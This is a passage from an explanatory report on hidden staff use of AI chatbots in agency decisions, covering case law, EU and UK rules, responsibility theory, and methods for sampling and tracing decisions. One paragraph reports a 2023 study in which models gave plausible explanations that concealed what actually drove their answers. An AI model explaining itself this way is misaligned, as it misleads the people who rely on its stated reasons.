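The dispute about the record came earlier and rested on different law. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make decisions, a court reviews an agency's action on the "whole record," which covers everything the decision-makers considered "directly or indirectly." The government's first 27 documents contained "no contemporaneous explanation of how grants were selected for termination." They did not show who had applied which criteria, so McMahon could not tell whether the reasons in the letters were the real ones. The government could not supply new reasons afterward, because a court must judge an agency's action on the grounds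 the agency relied on at the time.

An official who reads a memo based on a chatbot's answer has arguably considered that answer "indirectly," even without knowing it exists. But the agency can include the answer in the record only if someone kept it and tells the lawyers about it. US courts are also usually reluctant to question officials about how they reached a decision, a reluctance that dates back to the Supreme Court's 1941 ruling in *United States v. Morgan*. If the record seems complete without the chatbot's answer, people might therefore never look further.

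An organization may face little penalty for losing the evidence. McDonald, Fox and Nate Cavanaugh used the messaging app Signal, and some of their messages were lost. McMahon refused to impose sanctions because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the lawsuit. The most severe sanctions for lost electronic evidence require that intent, not just carelessness. If an agency's staff used a chatbot without logging in, and so kept no history, the agency could probably say truthfully that it hadn't meant to keep evidence out of a lawsuit.

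### The grounds that decided the case

McMahon did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, partly because recent Supreme Court orders had made it uncertain whether a district court could hear them. The plaintiffs won on three other grounds, none of which makes using AI unlawful.

First, DOGE had no authority from Congress to cancel the grants, and would have had none even if Fox had read every application by hand. Second, the cancellations violated the First Amendment by penalizing grantees for viewpoints and for a perceived association with the Biden administration. Third, they violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by using characteristics such as race, religion and sex to choose which grants to cancel.

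ChatGPT's answers were important evidence for the equal protection ground. One project would have held discussions about Chinese American veterans, and ChatGPT classified it as DEI because the project recognized their contributions. Another had veterans and other West Texans discussing books about war, and ChatGPT answered "No" because it "focuses on veterans." The comparison resembles an experiment that changes one feature of a file, although the two projects also differed in other ways. Fox defended some of the classifications under oath. He agreed that a documentary about a massacre of Black people in Louisiana was DEI because "It's focused on a singular race."

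McMahon also did not have to decide which individual grants depended on ChatGPT. The government argued that each grant needed separate examination, but the opinion treats the cancellations as one process applied to everyone. Whether a label was accurate, or whether "DOGE, ChatGPT, or DOGE using ChatGPT" had attached it, made no difference. The court certified one group of grantees whose grants carried the DEI label and another whose grants had ended without it. The second group suggests that a "No" from ChatGPT would often not have saved a grant. A person challenging a single benefits decision cannot avoid the question in this way and may have to show that the AI output affected that decision.

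The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit is reviewing the ruling to decide whether the cancellations violated equal protection, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a page about the case by the Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group. The plaintiffs have separately appealed over closed NEH offices and programs. ACLS, the scholarly association that leads the case, said that appeal would be argued on May 29, 2026.

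### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes. Even then, people generally have safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, these include the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

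An organization might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve every automated recommendation. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled out one version of this tactic in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, the agency described its method in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that it only supplied information while its customers made the decisions.

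The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. Without this rule, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Suppose a benefits caseworker pastes claimants' files into a chatbot, asks whether each person qualifies, and sends the answers to a team leader as personal recommendations. The team leader signs 97 of every 100 recommendations unchanged. The SCHUFA test depends on how strongly people rely on an output, not on whether they know where it came from. By that reasoning, the chatbot's answer could be the decision, and the team leader's ignorance would be no defense. But the Court of Justice has not ruled on such a case, and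 the argument could fail for several reasons.

One factor is what the caseworker did. If the caseworker compared each answer with the file and sometimes disagreed, a person did assess the claim. Another factor is the form of the output. "Does not qualify" works much like a low credit score, but a summary of medical letters only reports facts. A court might consider the summary too far from a decision, even if one false sentence in it settled the claim.

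The German court that referred the SCHUFA case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low. That is an agreement rate, which can be just as high when the tool has no effect on decisions. It is still reasonable to infer that banks relied on the scores, since they pay for them in order to use them. The 97% agreement rate in the benefits office would be much weaker evidence of reliance.

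Even a claimant who won this argument might not get an explanation. In February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated result about them. SCHUFA could describe its scoring method. In the benefits office, however, the chatbot's developer doesn't know that anyone used it to judge claims, the agency never set any criteria for it, and the caseworker may not have kept the question they asked it. The gap that the court closed in 2023 would reopen, this time because nobody has the explanation.

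Article 22 also covers only decisions about individuals. The city's committee voted on a budget, so residents who lost their visits probably couldn't invoke the article.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules, which took effect in February 2026, are more permissive than the EU's. Organizations can make most significant decisions automatically as long as they provide safeguards. These include telling people about the decision and letting them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. The stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

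Guidance on AI from the ICO, the UK's information regulator, helps define "meaningful", although it predates the Act. Under the guidance, reviewers must do more than routinely apply a system's recommendation. They need the authority and competence to go against it. They should weigh the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account.

In hidden cases, each person involved often lacks one element of this standard. McDonald was competent to judge the grants but had no authority to save them. The city's committee had the authority to reject the memo's conclusion but had not seen the evaluation. The analyst had the evaluation but didn't read it. Their combined involvement was not a meaningful review, because nobody could both compare the chatbot's sentence with the evidence and act on the result.

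A signatory can nonetheless pass the test without knowing about the AI. A team leader who reads the whole file and reaches an independent view has been meaningfully involved, regardless of who or what wrote the recommendation. Knowing would still help, because a reader who is told that a chatbot wrote a summary is more likely to think of checking its references and looking for omissions than one who believes an experienced colleague wrote it.

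Organizations may also have to prove that their staff properly reviewed a decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to remove drivers from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found this review little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had. An agency that didn't know a chatbot was involved would find it even harder to show that somebody had properly reviewed the chatbot's output.

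### Duties of organizations that deploy AI

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on "deployers" that apply before anything goes wrong. Deployers are organizations or people who use an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes. The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, which include those used to judge eligibility for public benefits, select job applicants and assess creditworthiness.

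| Deployer's duty for a high-risk system | What happens if staff use AI secretly |
|---|---|
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | Managers assign nobody, because they don't know there is anything to oversee |
| Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if the deployer controls them | The history is in an employee's private account |
| Tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them | The letter doesn't mention AI |
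| Explain the system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements, on request | The person doesn't know to ask |

Public bodies must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it for most of these purposes. An organization must know about the system to carry out any of these duties.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to postpone them. Under that agreement, the duties would apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits, hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

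It is also unclear when a general chatbot counts as high-risk. The classification depends mainly on the purpose its developer intended, and developers don't sell chatbots as tools for judging benefit claims. But an organization that gives a general system a high-risk purpose can take on the heavier duties of a provider, the Act's term for a developer. A caseworker using a private account might in theory make an agency a provider without its knowledge. Courts would have to decide whether the caseworker was acting under the agency's authority.

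The Act also exempts some systems that perform only a "preparatory task" and don't materially influence the outcome, unless they profile people. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the reasoning in the SCHUFA case. The city's chatbot did preparatory work by summarizing the evaluation, but its summary decided the vote. A sensible reading would give more weight to the condition about material influence, but an organization can apply that reading only after finding out how much the output influences the outcome.

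### Is there a responsibility gap?

These laws assume that some person or organization is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias questioned that assumption in a 2004 paper, *The responsibility gap*. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behavior and can control it. Matthias argued that when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. In his view, blaming them would be unjust and the machine can't take the blame, so nobody is responsible.

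Even when the person who signed a decision was never told about the AI, someone in the organization knew about the tool and chose to use it. The signatory lacked both knowledge and control, so the case can look like a perfect example of an accountability gap, but the ignorance has an ordinary cause. The committee didn't know about the chatbot because the analyst didn't mention it, just as a committee might not know that an analyst had copied a paragraph from an old report.

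The analyst could not predict which sentence would be false. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that this kind of unpredictability doesn't create a gap in responsibility either. If someone failed to manage a foreseeable risk, that person is indirectly responsible for the harm, and if nobody could reasonably have done more, the harm is nobody's fault. A driver with worn brakes doesn't need to know which pedestrian the car will hit to be responsible for hitting one. Chatbots are widely known to invent things, so the analyst took a foreseeable risk by pasting in an unchecked summary.

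The same reasoning can apply to the signatory. In 1983, the philosopher Holly Smith discussed "culpable ignorance", in which someone does wrong unknowingly because they earlier failed to find out. Craig Guildford, the chief constable who told Parliament that his force had not used AI, had known for weeks that members suspected it had. A committee member who receives an ordinary-looking memo has no such warning about it. But now that so many employees use AI, a committee that never asks how its memos are written is neglecting a foreseeable risk. It may be excusable for the committee not to know on the night of the vote that a chatbot was used, but it is much less excusable to have no rule about disclosure.

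Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci proposed in 2021 that there is more than one responsibility gap. For example, there may be no person who deserves blame, or no official who can explain a decision to the public. Hidden AI output is more likely to leave a decision without someone who can explain it than without someone to blame. An investigation can usually find someone who was careless, but that person often can't say why the model wrote what it did.

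### Who ends up with the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was more concerned that the wrong person gets blamed. Her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones* is named after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organization behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Much of the blame fell on the operators, who had mistakenly believed that a valve was closed. The light on their panel showed only that the system had signaled it to close.

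A signatory who was never told is a good candidate for this kind of blame, because the public can see the name on the letter. Unlike Elish's operators, though, the signatory had no part in operating the system. Inside the organization, blame is more likely to fall on the analyst, who would deserve some of it for choosing not to read the evaluation. But the manager who set the deadline would escape attention, as would the organization, which provided neither enough time nor an approved tool. If an investigation stops at the analyst, the next analyst will still have one evening to read 70 pages.

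In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named a different difficulty, the "problem of many hands," in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. In the city's case, the analyst pasted a page, the manager shortened a memo, and nine members read what they were given.

Thompson would assess each official's responsibility separately, rather than blame nobody or everyone equally. He would ask whether the official's act or omission contributed to the outcome, and whether the official acted in ignorance or under compulsion. By that test, the analyst is the most responsible and the manager less so. The members bear little responsibility for believing the sentence, but more for deciding from half a page when they could have asked for the evaluation. This distributes blame fairly, but it requires a record of who did what. Without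 the drafts and the chat history, nobody could tell the analyst's contribution from the manager's.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wrote in 1996 that people use computers as scapegoats, blaming the machine to end the inquiry. The government tried this openly in the grants case. When the AI is hidden, people can't blame it until someone discovers it, and then it becomes a convenient explanation for everything that went wrong. A council that announces "the chatbot got it wrong" has not explained why nobody compared the summary with its source.

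### Does the signature settle it?

One could reply that none of this is new. Ministers sign letters that officials drafted, judges issue opinions that clerks helped write, and whoever signs is responsible no matter who or what drafted the text.

A US court has applied this view to a lawyer who was never told that AI was used. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a brief, and it invented several court decisions. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without knowing about ChatGPT. The judge sanctioned both lawyers and their firm. LoDuca had not read any of the cited cases, though his signature certified that he had made a reasonable inquiry. McMahon used lawyers like these as a comparison, observing that most had accepted their punishment instead of blaming ChatGPT.

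Holding the signatory responsible has several advantages. Someone is always accountable for the decision, so an organization can't avoid accountability by keeping its managers ignorant. Signatories also have a reason to ask where a draft came from. The rule doesn't depend on detecting AI, which is often impossible, because signatories are just as responsible for a colleague's mistake as for a chatbot's.

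Holding the signatory responsible works best when the signatory can check the work. LoDuca could have looked up the cases in minutes. A minister who signs hundreds of letters can't reread every file, and the law doesn't expect it. In an earlier *Morgan* case, in 1936, the Supreme Court said that "the one who decides must hear," but it allowed subordinates to sift and analyze the evidence first. That arrangement depends on a competent subordinate doing the sifting. If a chatbot did it and nobody checked, the signatory is relying on an examination of the evidence that never took place. It is therefore fairer to hold senior signatories responsible for the process that produces their drafts, including whether staff must disclose AI use, than for every sentence.

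A signatory who accepts full responsibility still can't supply the missing reasons. If an official wrote the draft, the signatory can ask them to explain it, and the official can point to a page, admit a misreading or defend a judgment. Asking a chatbot produces new text, which may have little to do with how it arrived at the draft. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by arranging the sample questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always "A." The models then chose "A" more often, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. Current models are far more capable, but a fluent explanation still doesn't prove what produced an answer.

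People also misreport their own motives, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977, so the reasons they give are an imperfect standard. An official may sincerely cite the evidence when the real cause was dislike of the applicant. Even so, an official who has read the file can be cross-examined on it, and a claimant can show that the stated reason doesn't fit the facts, whereas the city's committee could only repeat the sentence in its memo.

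The signatory could now read the evidence and find good reasons for the same result, but US administrative law would treat those as reasons for a new decision. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court rejected an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, against the managers of a company in reorganization, because the stated grounds didn't support it. The Court would not uphold the order on other grounds the commission might have used. The commission reconsidered and reached the same result for different reasons, which the Court accepted in 1947. The city's committee could also read the evaluation and vote again. It might still end the visits, perhaps because the group studied was too small to justify the cost, but the residents would then have a reason they could dispute.

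## How should the methods be combined, and what does a search cost?

An organization can start its search with the decisions that could hurt people most and trace the reasons for them backward. If it starts with a list of AI tools instead, it will spend much of the search on harmless uses, such as polished emails. Suppose an agency has 400 caseworkers who together make 40,000 benefit decisions a year. These numbers are invented, but a real agency could use the same arithmetic.

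### Tracing the gravest decisions

The agency sorts its decisions by how a wrong decision would affect someone. About 3,000 a year stop or refuse money that people need for rent, food or care. Another 9,000 reduce a payment or demand repayment, and the remaining 28,000 grant or renew a benefit. A random sample of 300 from all 40,000 would include only about 22 of the most serious decisions, so the agency draws all 300 from those 3,000. It samples 25 a month, within a few weeks of each decision, while caseworkers still remember the claim and the logs exist.

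A reviewer traces each file backward from the decision letter. Suppose one letter refuses a disability benefit because the claimant can "prepare a meal unaided". The reviewer finds the same phrase in the caseworker's memo, which summarizes a 14-page report by an occupational therapist. The report says the claimant can cook only when someone else is present. The reviewer asks how 14 pages became one paragraph, and the caseworker shows the summary in a chatbot's history. If the caseworker had forgotten using the chatbot, the reviewer could have compared the memo's version history with the logs from the afternoon it was written.

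Some traces are inconclusive. Suppose 240 of the 300 lead to a person who read the source, 24 lead to an AI output, and 36 can't be completed, perhaps because the caseworker has left or a contractor wrote the report. If the agency counted those 36 as free of AI, it would report AI involvement in 8% of the files. If all 36 involved AI, the share would be 20%. The 36 files are also a finding, because the agency refused people money and can't show where its reasons came from.

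Reviewers then compare each AI passage with its source. If nine of the 24 passages misstate their sources, the agency should decide those nine claims again immediately, without first proving that the error changed the result. Reviewers will also find mistakes that people made without AI, and the claimants affected by those mistakes need a new decision just as much.

Nine files in 300 is 3%, which implies about 90 such errors among the 3,000 most serious decisions, with a 95% range of roughly 40 to 170. The agency has found only nine of the people affected. It can look for the others among the same caseworkers' files, and ask whether those caseworkers shared their prompts with colleagues.

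### What the other methods add

Surveys, logs and text checks can show reviewers where else to look. Replays and planted errors measure how far decisions depend on AI, which tracing alone can't do.

| Method | Catches | Misses | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | Tasks for which people use AI, including on their own phones | Use that staff hide or don't recognize; which decisions it affected | 110 hours, including ten minutes from each caseworker |
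| Device and network logs | Teams that contact AI services from office computers | Phones, outside documents, and what people did with the answers | 80 hours, plus legal advice |
| Text checks | Chatbot remarks, nonexistent references, long unedited passages | Reworded or shortened text | 90 hours to trace 60 flagged files |
| Tracing sampled files | Reasons that came from AI, or that nobody can source | Private use that a caseworker conceals | 450 hours, at 90 minutes a file |
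| Replay or planted errors | Whether AI output changes decisions | AI output that nobody has identified | 200 hours for 200 closed files, plus expert time to write the errors |

The total is about 930 hours, or nearly six months of one person's work. Tracing all 40,000 files at the same speed would take about 31 years. The 90 minutes per file is a guess, so the agency should time the first month's 25 files before it sets a budget. Almost all of the cost is people's time, since software can run quickly; the agent detector in *Detecting Shadow AI*, for example, scans a computer in about 0.15 seconds.

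Reviewers should trace the 60 files that the text checks flag, but keep them separate from the random sample, because adding files that already look suspicious would inflate the estimate.

The 24 files traced to AI are too few to show how readily caseworkers follow it, so the agency also needs the test with planted errors.

### How much can 300 files prove?

The formula for spreadsheet errors also works for sampled files. If a share $p$ of files contains hidden AI material, a random sample of $n$ files includes at least one of them with probability

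$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

| Share of files with hidden AI material | Chance of finding any in 100 files | In 300 files | In 300 files, if the check misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39% | 78% | 53% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 78% |
| 2% | 87% | Over 99% | 95% |

Now suppose reviewers trace all 300 files successfully and find no AI at all. If the true share were 1%, they would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one case, so the share is probably lower than that. Statisticians have a shortcut for this calculation, the *rule of three*, which puts the upper limit at $3/n$. It comes from asking which share would produce an empty sample only 5% of the time:

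$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A share just below 1% could still mean almost 30 people a year among the 3,000 most serious decisions. The result also doesn't apply to the other 37,000 decisions. The agency has to draw the files from all its teams, because a sample of 300 files from three teams would mostly reflect those three teams.

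The rule assumes that reviewers recognize every case. If they catch only a share $s$ of the files that contain AI material, the limit becomes

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{s\,n}$$

A check that misses half the cases raises the limit from 1% to 2%, and the agency would need 600 clean files to get back to 1%. A text detector that identified only a tenth of heavily edited AI passages would raise the limit to 10%, so finding nothing would be almost useless.

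The agency can estimate $s$ by asking volunteers to prepare some files with a chatbot and mixing these into the reviewers' pile. If reviewers catch 10 of 20, the best estimate is 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 27%, which would make the limit 3.7%. Volunteers have no reason to hide what they did, so reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of the cases that staff conceal.

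### Monitoring law

Employers' right to monitor staff varies by country. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had recorded an engineer's messages on a work account, including private ones, and then fired him. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, because the Romanian courts had not established whether the company had told him in advance how closely it would monitor him, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

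In 2023, the UK's ICO issued guidance on monitoring workers. It expects employers to tell staff about monitoring, to assess the privacy risks first if they are likely to be high, and normally to consult workers or their representatives. It accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances.

In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, has a say in any technology that can monitor their behavior or performance. In January 2024 the Hamburg labor court ruled that a works council could not stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, partly because the company couldn't see what they did there. An approved chatbot with a central history leaves the best evidence of AI use, but it would probably require the council's agreement.

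US employers generally have more freedom to monitor their own systems, though some states, including New York, require private employers to give written notice. Public agencies must also respect the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a police department's search of an officer's messages on a work pager because the search had a legitimate work purpose and was narrow. The department examined only two months of messages and removed those sent off duty.

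Tracing sampled files is easier to justify under all these rules than reading every prompt, because the files are the agency's own records and reviewers need to check the logs only for a particular memo and afternoon.

### False accusations and concealment

The sampling formula also shows how easily a detector can implicate innocent staff. Suppose the agency runs a text detector on a memo from every decision, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of human-written memos. A caseworker who writes 100 memos a year and never uses AI has a $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 87%, chance of at least one false flag. Even at an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is almost 10%, so if none of the 400 caseworkers used AI, about 38 of them would still be expected to be flagged each year.

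This calculation treats the memos as independent. But someone whose ordinary style resembles AI text may be flagged several times, and a manager could easily mistake those flags for independent evidence. Reviewers can avoid much of this danger by asking where a statement came from instead of whether the caseworker used AI. A caseworker who wrote the memo unaided can answer by opening the source.

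Punishment can also make the search harder. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends a "positive and no-blame approach" in *Shadow IT* (2023), because people become reluctant to report their own unapproved tools when a colleague has been punished. The advice is sensible, but the NCSC offers no measurements to support it.

Suppose the agency dismisses three caseworkers and the share of files in which reviewers find AI falls from 8% to 4%. Staff may be using AI half as often, or reviewers may be catching half as much of it because staff have switched to their phones. The agency would need new evidence about $s$ before it could call the dismissals a success.

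### Do bans work?

Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, modeled how different policies affect the risk from employees' private AI accounts. They concluded that bans leave the risk nearly unchanged, but this result follows mostly from how they built the model. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites the result as evidence that prohibition alone doesn't solve the problem.

The model has five levels of governance, with a ban at the bottom. Its main measure, the gap, is the share of the protections in standard AI frameworks that an organization can't enforce on private accounts. If an organization uses $c$ of seven types of security control, such as software that blocks uploads of sensitive data, the gap is

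$$0.77 \times \left(1 - 0.90 \times \frac{c}{7}\right)$$

Bello and Hastings assume that an organization with a ban uses none of the seven controls, so its gap is 0.77, the model's baseline. With all seven, the gap is 0.08. An organization that enforced its ban by blocking AI websites would have one control and, by the same formula, a gap of 0.67. The model therefore shows that an unenforced ban changes nothing if only enforcement counts. They chose the parameters themselves and describe the results as showing a direction, not measured effects.

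The model also mainly concerns leaked data. None of the seven controls checks whether a sentence in a memo is true, and Bello and Hastings acknowledge that such controls can't catch invented court cases like those in *Mata v. Avianca*.

Observed behavior is better evidence, but it is mixed. Hundreds of ICML reviewers broke a ban they had agreed to, while one of the Australian infrastructure operators credited blocking for its lack of shadow AI. Bello and Hastings describe a US community bank that blocked unapproved AI sites in 2026 after an employee uploaded customers' Social Security numbers to an AI application. The employee had used a personal device, so a block on the office network would not have stopped the upload. The bank also restricted access to the data, which could help on any device.

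### Amnesties, approved tools and source notes

In an amnesty, staff can report past AI use for a limited time without facing discipline. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much hidden AI use an amnesty reveals, but the agency could measure its own. If caseworkers used the amnesty to report six of the 24 AI-assisted files that reviewers later traced, it revealed about a quarter of such files.

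An amnesty can't cancel the agency's duties to other people. For example, if a caseworker admits to pasting claimants' medical letters into a private account, the agency may have 72 hours to notify the regulator of a data breach under the GDPR. The agency should have lawyers and spare reviewers ready before it offers the amnesty.

Approved tools that keep a history make AI use easier to trace, but they don't stop people from using unapproved ones. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that shadow AI persisted after organizations introduced official alternatives. In a Microsoft survey of UK workers, 41% attributed their use of unapproved tools to habits from private life, while 28% said their company offered no approved option. Microsoft sells AI tools to companies, so it had little reason to understate the second figure.

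A mandatory source note records where a statement came from and whether AI helped produce it. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* describes a partial version that Australia's Department of Finance introduced in 2026. The department's staff must disclose AI content that significantly influences decisions, that readers could mistake for human work, or that no subject expert has checked. They do not have to disclose routine AI drafting or summarizing that they have reviewed and approved.

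These rules conflict in the cases that matter here. The analyst in the invented city could have skimmed and approved the chatbot's summary, considering it routine. No one could see until after the vote that one of its sentences had significantly influenced a decision.

The benefits agency could avoid this problem by requiring a page reference for every fact that supports a refusal, whoever or whatever wrote the sentence. The caseworker in the example would have had to find the page about cooking and would probably have noticed the words about someone else being present. Everyone would follow the same rule, so it would not expose AI users to the loss of trust that disclosure tends to bring. Staff might still copy page numbers from a chatbot without looking at the pages, but reviewers could check the references in a few minutes per file. The main drawback is the extra work for caseworkers.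 If each of the 3,000 most serious decisions took ten minutes longer, the rule would add 500 hours of work a year, slightly more than tracing the sample would take.

### Does official guidance cover discovery?

Most recent government guidance tells organizations to register the AI they know about. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) has the most detailed requirements. Its current policy took effect on December 15, 2025 (DTA, *Implementation*, 2025). Federal agencies have 12 months from that date to create a register of the AI uses the policy covers, and must then share it with the DTA every six months (DTA, *Strategy and oversight*).

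DTA's *Appendix A* includes any use that will "materially influence administrative decisions", which is close to this report's definition of dependence. It excludes incidental uses, such as internet searches with AI features, unless they meet one of the policy's criteria. An agency may not know whether a search was incidental until it has investigated the decision. For example, the West Midlands officer's Copilot search might have looked incidental at the time.

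The DTA goes a little beyond registration. Its *Preparedness and operations* requires a way for staff to report AI safety concerns. The DTA's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* recommends monitoring usage and documenting AI use, and warns that restrictive policies drive staff to hide their AI use. These measures could reveal some hidden use, but the DTA does not tell agencies to check their registers against a sample of decisions.

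The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) recommends a live inventory of "all deployed AI systems", but its governance advice doesn't explain how to find systems that nobody has listed. In March 2026 a minister said that an online AI Knowledge Hub had superseded the playbook, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two months later, the National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) still recommended the playbook as a valuable resource.

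The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) covers discovery, but mainly of tools. Its *Shadow IT* guidance lists network scanners and other ways to find unknown devices and services. In September 2026 the NCSC addressed shadow AI directly, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports its advice to reduce such use rather than try to eliminate it. The NCSC was mainly concerned with leaked data and attacks on computer systems, so an organization could follow its advice closely without ever checking a decision letter.

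The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also separates listing AI systems from watching for security problems. In its 2024 guidance on generative AI, NIST suggests that organizations add such systems to their inventories. Its general cybersecurity framework recommends monitoring how staff use technology, which could reveal an unapproved chatbot. In December 2025, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues published a preliminary draft that adapts the framework to AI, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

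The National Audit Office's guide for audit committees, which oversee how public bodies manage risk, suggests questions about strategy, data, security and pilots. It notes that AI can work inside ordinary software without users noticing, but none of its questions would require anyone to look for AI that staff had not reported. A committee could add a test by picking five of last month's refusals at random and asking someone to show where each reason came from. If a fifth of the agency's refusals had a reason that came from hidden AI or that nobody could trace, a sample of five would include at least one of them about two times in three.
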